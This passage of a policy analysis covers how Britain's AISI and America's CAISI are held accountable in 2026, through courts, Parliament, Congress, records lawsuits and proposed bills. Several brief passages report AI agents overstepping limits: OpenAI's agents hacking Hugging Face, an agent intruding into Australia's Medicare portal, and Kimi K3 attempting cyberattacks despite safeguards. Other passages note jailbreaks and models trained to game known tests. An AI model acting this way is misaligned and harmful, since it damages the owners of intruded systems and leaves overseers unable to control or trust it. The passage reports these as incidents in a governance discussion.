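The definition also depends on people being able to tell who the actor is. By autumn 2026 the commerce secretary and White House officials were both managing CAISI, so if someone asked who had decided to withhold an assessment, each could say the other had.

### Why courts rarely review advice

American courts can generally review only "final" actions by an agency. In Bennett v. Spear (1997), the Supreme Court said that an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and legal rights, duties or consequences follow. A CAISI report that a model is dangerous might meet the first condition but fails the second, because nobody has to act on it.

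Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), an earlier case, is even closer to CAISI's position. The Court declined to review a census report that the commerce secretary had sent to the president, because the report had no direct legal effect until the president acted. It also held that the president is not an "agency" under the law that allows such reviews. CAISI's private briefings to the White House would probably escape review for the same reasons.

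Courts can review advice when the law attaches consequences to ignoring it. In Bennett, wildlife officials wrote an opinion that another agency was technically free to reject, but rejecting it would have exposed that agency to penalties. The Court allowed a challenge to the opinion. If Congress gave CAISI's findings similar weight, developers could challenge them more easily.

British courts sometimes review non-binding government guidance, but in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held in R (A) v Home Secretary that the main question is whether the guidance approves or encourages unlawful conduct. An AISI recommendation to fix a jailbreak does neither, and a claimant would also have to discover that AISI had made it.

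Even a formal order can take effect before a court has time to consider it. The non-profit Protect Democracy said in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a case about access to government records, that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June export controls.

### Three cases about official pressure

The US Supreme Court has been more willing to intervene when officials press private companies to suppress speech. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but it told distributors in its notices that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers also visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and he stopped selling them. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even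 though the distributor was legally free to refuse.

In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA could proceed with its claim. It said that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use the threat of punishment to suppress its views. The ruling was of limited practical use to the NRA, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages.

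In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful. The plaintiffs could not show that a particular official had probably caused a particular removal, or that pressure from officials was likely to cause their posts to be removed in the future. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure.

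To hold an institute responsible, someone who lost access to a model would have to show that the developer would not have restricted it anyway. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to measure an institute's influence. The better an institute is at persuading developers that a change is in their own interest, the harder it is for anyone else to prove that the institute caused it.

The June 2026 request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners partly resembles Bantam Books. The White House offices that made it did not administer export controls, but the Commerce Department did and had just used them against Anthropic. OpenAI might have argued that the request was a veiled threat, but it would also have had to argue that releasing a model is protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. OpenAI complied instead, as companies that depend on the government's goodwill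 will usually have good reason to do.

### Parliament's questions

A parliamentary committee can ask AISI what it does and why even when there is no legal decision to review, but only if AISI attends.

In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the request had gone "unconfirmed until this week". AISI had by then replied to the committee's staff, but proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne called the meeting central to the evidence the committee needed and asked for a new date in a week when Parliament was sitting.

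One badly handled invitation is weak evidence that AISI avoids scrutiny. AISI may have been busy, and its director wrote to a committee chair that same month about being denied Mythos 5.1. But the episode shows how little a committee can do about a delay. Committees can summon witnesses, but the Commons last fined anyone in 1666. Byrne's main sanctions were to publish his letter and send a copy to the AI minister.

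AISI's staff also cannot speak freely to Parliament. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their direction, and the minister is supposed to answer to Parliament. Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses updated on AISI's work, but he no longer oversees it, and his promise did not commit him or his successors to revealing any particular finding.

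MPs can also question the companies. On 13 October, what appears to be the same committee under a longer name heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". If AISI helped persuade OpenAI, this would be the most important example of its influence on a release. LBC doesn't mention AISI having such a role, and only OpenAI and AISI would know if it did.

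According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee has since concluded that ministers should decide which risks society accepts, because they answer to Parliament, and that AISI should supply the evidence. This division is sensible in principle, but Parliament cannot judge whether a minister used the evidence well without seeing some of it.

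### Congress's questions

Members of Congress had more specific complaints about CAISI. Senator Budd had already asked the White House in June to let it publish again. On 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify three things by 1 September: the removal of two CAISI directors, the removal of documents about its testing agreements, and the block on its assessments. (One of the two, Chris Fall, had officially resigned.)

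Khanna could point to the AI Action Plan's written recommendation on publishing evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He cited reports that CAISI had stopped including such findings in its published evaluations. The recommendation left officials a lot of discretion, but it gave him a standard to judge them by, which he would have lacked if he had asked about an American model.

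CAISI still published some of its work. In July, it and AISI jointly reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. The public therefore learned about a weakness in a Chinese competitor's model while CAISI kept quiet about the American models it had tested.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they wanted an unclassified explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that a "black-box" process could drive customers towards Chinese models.

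None of these letters could compel an answer. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that power. In an August letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) told the director of a different White House programme that, as members of the minority, they could not make him testify.

Congress controls CAISI's budget, but cutting that $10 million because the assessments had stopped would punish the testers for a decision that White House officials made. The threat of a cut would deter those officials only if they wanted CAISI to have the money.

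### A seven-page framework that the public cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing new models by its 1 August 2026 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official reportedly said the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

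Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. A company that the government does not choose as a "trusted partner" (a customer with early access to a model) cannot find out why. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group added that the administration had a record of using its regulatory power to play companies off against each other. This is the plaintiff's accusation, but nobody can check whether favouritism affected the choice of partners without knowing the criteria.

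In September the parties agreed on which records the government would look for. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal deliberation or legal advice |
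| A draft executive order from May, cited for the programme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Either the official was wrong in August to imply that the framework was unclassified, or the government has since classified at least part of it. A judge could ask which is true. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims.

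The government has a stronger case for applying the commercial exemption to the messages about partners. It said it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can qualify as confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government promised to do the same. An agency can therefore make information harder to obtain by promising secrecy when collecting it. But the exemption would not cover the criteria officials used to choose names from those lists.

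The lawsuit revealed a little. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was approving partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The public also learned that the framework is only seven pages long. This took 12 weeks, during which Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

British law has similar limits. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request its records, but the department can refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial interests. Information that AISI received from a company in confidence has especially strong protection. AISI's own test results may not count as received from a company, so the department would probably need another reason to withhold them.

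### Whether agencies should use informal pressure at all

In *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority*, the law professor Lars Noah (1997) criticised "administrative arm-twisting", in which an agency threatens to impose a penalty or withhold a benefit to get a company to do something the agency could not require directly. For example, a regulator might hint that a drug approval will go faster if the company agrees to an extra condition. Noah objected that agencies could use such threats to avoid the limits in their statutes and the procedures for making rules. They could also avoid judicial review, since companies that need an agency's approval rarely sue it.

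His criticism applies poorly to AISI, which has no penalty to threaten and little to withhold, but much better to the request about GPT-5.6. Trump's executive order had ruled out using its testing framework to create a mandatory licence, yet OpenAI limited the model's release to partners that the government had approved. Export controls could have kept the model from foreigners, but they would not normally let officials choose among American customers. The government may therefore have obtained by request something it had no legal power to order.

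The best reply to Noah is that companies may be worse off without informal pressure. If officials had been unable to ask OpenAI for a limited release, they might have imposed export controls, as they did on Anthropic, and OpenAI might have had to switch the model off for everyone. This argument works only if the alternative is both lawful and likely, because a company gets nothing in return for agreeing to a request backed by a threat the government could not lawfully carry out. A company can also agree because it finds the officials' reasons convincing.

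Tim Wu (2011), also a law professor, defended informal threats in *Agency Threats*, arguing that they are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, as with a new technology. If an agency writes a binding rule too early, it may be stuck with a bad one, but if it waits, companies may settle into harmful practices. A warning is easier to withdraw than a rule. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in mature industries.

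Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions unusually well. AISI estimated in April 2026 that models' capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow 64-fold on the same measure during the two years an agency might take to write a rule, and a rule that named a particular test could easily be useless by then.

But the same speed is also a problem for Wu's argument, because if the industry never settled down, officials would always have an excuse not to make rules. Jerry Brito replied to Wu in 2014 that agency threats undermine the rule of law because they escape the usual checks. People outside the negotiation also have no say. When a US agency proposes a formal rule, a hospital or a small software company can usually comment on it, but neither could comment on the list of partners for GPT-5.6.

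Wu is probably right about requests that are easy to meet, reversible and open to refusal, such as asking a developer to fix a jailbreak. Noah's objections become stronger as a request becomes more burdensome, lasts longer or affects more people who were not consulted. They are strong when officials decide who may use a model, especially if those officials keep their criteria secret.

### Influence that nobody authorised

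An institute can gradually acquire a role that no legislature gave it. According to the 10 Downing Street release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

The standards are for discussion, and the prime minister approved the work, so AISI has not taken this role for itself. But developers might adopt the standards early because they expect governments to require them later. Companies would then, in practice, be following rules that AISI wrote and Parliament never voted on. The same thing could happen on a smaller scale if several developers changed their safety tests to match what AISI's staff usually ask for.

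This matters more because people often disagree about what makes a model safer. A stricter filter may stop an attacker but also hinder a legitimate security researcher, and deciding how to balance the two is partly political. Ministers can authorise AISI to make such choices, but they can't meaningfully answer for ones they don't know about.

### Responsibility without power

The opposite problem is holding an institute responsible for something it could not control. Neither AISI nor CAISI can make anyone act on its findings, yet governments and companies use the institutes' tests to reassure the public.

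In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used its early access to Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance, according to Hansard. In September, after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill all humans, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Neither statement covered what AISI had found in those models or whether the developers had fixed it.

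Anthropic used government testing in a similar way when it objected to the June export controls, pointing out that testers had found no universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in Fable. This was more informative because it included a result, though a peer later said that AISI had found other ways round the safeguards. A company can choose which findings to mention, and an institute that has promised confidentiality can't easily disclose the others.

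Suppose an institute reports ten flaws in a model, the developer fixes seven and releases it, and a criminal exploits one of the other three. The public may wrongly assume that the government's testers approved the model. The testers may even have warned the developer about that flaw, but they might have to break a promise of confidentiality to say so. Meanwhile, the developer has benefited from its association with the institute. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX also gave passengers false reassurance, but Congress could fairly blame the FAA because it had the power to refuse certification.

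### Whether secrecy is the price of access

The main defence of this secrecy is that developers would show the institutes much less without it. OpenAI probably would not have shown AISI its exact safety policies and its monitor's reasoning if AISI had to publish everything it received. Publishing a working jailbreak could also help attackers.

This is a good argument for keeping some things secret, at least for a while. It is a much weaker reason to hide whether a test took place, how long it lasted or whether the developer fixed what the testers found. OpenAI itself published much of this information about GPT-5.6 and kept working with AISI on its next flagship model.

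Developers can also tolerate more openness than this defence implies. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the groups published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts within roughly six weeks of the incident. OpenAI was under unusual pressure to be open and had chosen the investigators, so it might not accept the same terms for routine tests. Still, detailed publication evidently did not prevent the investigation.

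The need for access is an even weaker reason to hide the American framework. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that the participating companies would know its details, so secrecy does not keep the rules from them. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* notes the White House's separate position that parts of the evaluation legitimately need protection for security reasons. That is persuasive for the classified thresholds, which could show a hostile government what American agencies consider dangerous, but it is hard to see why it would cover every line of a document about how companies take part. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter was encouraging both secrecy and executive discretion.

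Some oversight bodies can examine confidential work without publishing it. Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office both have legal rights to see government records, and congressional intelligence committees routinely hear classified evidence. An auditor could check, without publishing any jailbreaks, whether AISI followed up the flaws it reported. This would give somebody outside the institute and the company a chance to notice a pattern of bad advice, though it would not tell the hospital why its requests had stopped working.

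At present, the government mostly decides which private advice becomes public. Burnham read AISI's November letter aloud to MPs and asked the institute to publish it. The letter supported his case for international rules. If it had criticised his policy, he could have kept it to himself, and the committee would not have known to ask for it.

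## Proposals for rewriting the mandates

The American bill with the clearest support would make CAISI permanent but give it no power over developers. In Britain, a parliamentary committee wants a law granting the right to access models and the power to halt their release, while ministers still prefer voluntary testing.

### Making CAISI permanent

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write most of CAISI's current role into law and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with supporters from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

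As introduced, the bill keeps testing voluntary and denies the centre's director any regulatory or enforcement authority. It authorises $20 million a year, twice CAISI's appropriation but less than a quarter of AISI's budget. Transformer reported that some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding that amount. The commerce secretary could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The law would expire after five years.

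Obernolte argues mainly for continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he calls it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, also supports making CAISI permanent but wants it to concentrate on standards. Four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

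One clause would require the White House to include the director in any "interagency process" on AI policy and would let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. This could have mattered in June 2026, because CAISI had nobody in the first White House discussions about Mythos. If those discussions counted as an interagency process, the clause would have given the director a seat in them. That would have been a real gain, though the other officials could still have ignored the director.

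The best objection is that a permanent CAISI could be as easy to bypass as the present one. Under the bill, the director "may" publish assessments, so a director who wanted to keep publishing in June could legally have done so. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term or limits on dismissal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI would do much the same as it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

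### Moving CAISI out of NIST

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The narrower bill would only allow the commerce secretary to study such a move. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have also considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State.

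They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing that might delay a product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

But White House officials, rather than NIST, seem to have held CAISI back. They stopped it from publishing and reportedly forced out Collin Burns, and they could do the same to a centre in any department. Moving to the War Department might give CAISI more standing with security officials, but it would probably publish even less there. Leaving Commerce would also take CAISI further from the officials who impose export controls. And CAISI would lose its connection to NIST, which companies know for measurement and voluntary standards and which may be part of why they cooperate.

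### Private auditors with a government licence

The draft Great American AI Act would also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer met the law's safety requirements and had an adequate plan for managing risks, and CAISI would receive the results. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call.

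That is $365 million over a full year, or about 0.9% of revenue for a company with revenue of $40 billion. The maximum under the EU AI Act is 3%. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft also authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, which would give it slightly more than AISI's £66 million.

CAISI would for the first time have a licence to withhold, though only from auditors. An auditor that approved a careless developer could lose its licence and therefore its business. The main weakness is that developers would choose and pay their auditors, so a lenient auditor might attract more clients. Transformer also noted that developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations. Two audits a year may be too few. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 less than three months apart, so both could easily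 have launched before an auditor examined them.

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both favour disclosure and outside auditing (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The dispute is mostly about the measures proposed alongside audits. A bipartisan federal draft would place a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Illinois lawmakers have already passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits, the first of its kind in any state according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), and Trahan's office said the draft would bring such rules under federal law. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

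Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills. They put the audit rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 17 September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control the House. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to chair the committee that has the FRONTIER Act. Most Democrats disliked the draft's limits on state laws, so its sponsors may have to narrow them next year.

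### A right to information without a right to block

A legislature could give an institute the power to compel information but not to order remedies, much as Congress did for the National Transportation Safety Board. The institute could demand a model, test records or the logs from an incident, but the developer would still decide which models to release.

The British government has moved a little way towards this. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and allow proper review of the serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine noted that many details were still undecided. The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report incidents.

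However, companies can only report incidents they have noticed. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, argued that a reporting duty would achieve little unless companies also monitored what their agents were doing. He pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light.

A developer could also hand over everything and then ignore the findings. A duty to reply would make that more awkward. If OpenAI had been required to answer each of AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 in writing, officials would know which jailbreaks it had fixed and which it had decided not to fix. But the FAA answered the board's letters about ADS-B In for years without changing its position.

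### Compulsory testing with a power to stop

In *Safety first?* (May 2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made an early case for giving AISI much stronger powers. It wrote that three of the four main developers had failed to provide the early access AISI had asked for. The report wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that looked too unsafe. It compared this to medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator approves them. An effective safety regulator would cost more than £100 million a year by its estimate, which an industry levy could fund.

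The same article offers a good argument against blocking releases, which is that current tests cannot establish whether a model is safe. Developers can train a model to do well on a known test, or change the model after testing. Much of the danger also depends on the product someone builds with it.

Even a fairly accurate test could block many safe models. Suppose 10 out of 200 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked releases would be mistakes. The regulator could reduce that number by ordering more tests before deciding, but this would take time, and one of the developer's competitors might launch first.

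The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the power to block AI releases has to come before good tests exist. Drug companies run thorough trials because they cannot sell their drugs otherwise, and AI developers would have the same reason to help improve tests. That is plausible, but decisions would be based on poor tests for some years.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, revived the idea on 18 November 2026. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to access models, require evidence of safety before release, or restrict or halt deployment. The MPs also want developers to have a general legal duty to prevent harm. Such a duty could make a company answer for its choices afterwards without requiring an official to approve each model.

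In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, US House members proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). One danger is that officials may use such a power without waiting for the testers, as the June export controls suggest.

### What British ministers have said

In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to UK Parliament.

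Narayan was more open to change when he gave evidence on 8 July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing for AISI's access to models, but he wanted to judge any new system by whether it would improve on the present one, which he thought was working. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that AISI had had time to produce only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that the testing was inadequate.

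Maynard then asked whether Britain could stop models from going out. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan replied, adding that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. Developers can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Narayan concluded that Britain should also make its essential services harder to attack, which is sensible whatever powers AISI has. But a legal power could delay the launch of a closed model in Britain, though not elsewhere.

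He was still unenthusiastic about legislation by the autumn, after AISI had lost access to new American models. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He also argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material mainly risks being sued. In any case, copyright limits on training in Britain would not give AISI access to a model trained in California.

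Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants his proposed international agreement to include independent checks on developers. For now, according to 10 Downing Street, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations, which leaves them free to decline.

### Whether compulsion would end candour

The main argument against a legal right of access is that developers might comply with the law but stop volunteering help. A statute can require a copy of the model by a certain date much more easily than it can require an engineer to mention that one filter has always been unreliable. Parliament could require the kind of help that OpenAI gave AISI's testers with GPT-5.6, but only if the law's drafters knew what to ask for.

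Narayan supported the voluntary system by noting that Britain had early access without a statute, and that he knew of no country outside the United States that had it because of one. This shows that a law is not necessary for early access. It provides little evidence about whether a law would make developers less open, because the governments these companies deal with most had not tried compulsory testing before release.

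Aviation provides some support for the fear that people will share less with an agency that can punish them. In 1975, the FAA offered pilots limited immunity if they reported their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year, the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports and remove the names. A large company with lawyers may behave differently from individual pilots protecting their careers, though.

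Gaining statutory powers may not change how a regulator works. The Bank of England, for example, still relied mainly on private discussion after it gained them. The EU's experience is ambiguous, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have left gaps in their incident reports out of caution or because they did not know the answers.

The fear that a legal right to test would make developers less candid is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it, and voluntary testing has not reliably produced openness either. A rough calculation shows how much candour could be lost before a law left testers worse off. Suppose testers get 80% of new models voluntarily and find ten serious flaws in each. That averages eight flaws per new model, counting the untested ones. With a legal right to test every model, testers would find more flaws overall as long as they averaged more than eight per model. The break-even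 point is probably lower, because the models that developers withhold may well have the most flaws.

The AI Security and Innovation Act is meant to protect developers who share information candidly with CAISI. CAISI could not publish that information without the developer's consent, and no American government, federal or local, could use it to regulate the developer's related activity. This might make companies more open, but it could also leave officials unable to act on a danger they know about. The Act would probably not have prevented the June export controls, since the evidence that prompted them did not come through CAISI.

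A compromise would be to leave testing with AISI and give any power to stop a release to a separate regulator. Developers might talk more freely to testers who could not punish them. But they would want to know when AISI would pass a finding to the regulator, and if AISI promised never to pass on anything serious, the regulator would lack the information it needed to decide whether to stop a release.

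### Keeping access voluntary and widening AISI's work

Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed in November 2026 that AISI should depend less on early access, which it can no longer take for granted. They want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and check other companies' systems. AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI in essential services, and the national accreditation body could then certify the firms that met them. They also want AISI to do more research on verification, or ways to check what a developer or an AI agent has actually done.

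None of this requires the US government's permission. AISI would also have more influence over ordinary British companies that use AI, most of which it never deals with now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's mandate deliberately, and that its technical staff could have too much to do.

A bigger problem is that AISI's standing comes largely from seeing the newest models. If it saw them only after launch, its advice to ministers would be less current, and its requirements for other testers might be based on last year's risks. The plan would work better as a fallback if AISI loses access again than as a replacement for that access.

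### What each design would have changed in 2026

The table applies each proposal to the main events of 2026: the June export controls, the halt to CAISI's publications, CAISI's loss of independence and AISI's loss of early access. It assumes that each proposal had been law since the start of the year and that a British law would cover only models on sale in Britain.

| Design | Access | Publication | Independence | Release decisions |
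|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make CAISI permanent | No change, as testing stays voluntary | A director could have refused to stop, at some risk to the job | Harder to abolish, but the director is still easy to replace | A seat in White House discussions, without a veto |
| Move CAISI out of NIST | Little change | Probably less in a security department | Little protection from the White House | No change in who decides |
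| Licensed auditors | Auditors see more, but AISI gains nothing | Developers publish more, but CAISI could still have gone quiet | A source of evidence outside government, paid for by developers | None stopped, though an auditor's view of Fable's jailbreak might have helped |
| Right to information only | Stronger grounds for resisting the White House request, but no right to Mythos 5.1 | No change without a separate duty to publish | AISI relies less on developers' goodwill | No direct change |
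| Compulsory testing with a power to stop | AISI tests each model before its British launch, which may come late | Probably more, since a regulator must defend a refusal | Less reliance on developers, but more political pressure | Could have delayed Fable 5 in Britain, but not in the US |
| Voluntary access and wider work | No change | AISI publishes more research that needs no early access | AISI depends less on Washington | No change |

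None of these proposals would have prevented the June export controls, because they all leave the Commerce Department's licensing powers unchanged. The halt to CAISI's publications would have been easier to prevent. Congress could require the director to publish unclassified assessments by changing "may" to "shall" in the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would also have to narrow the confidentiality clause, or a developer could still keep the most useful parts of an assessment private by refusing consent.
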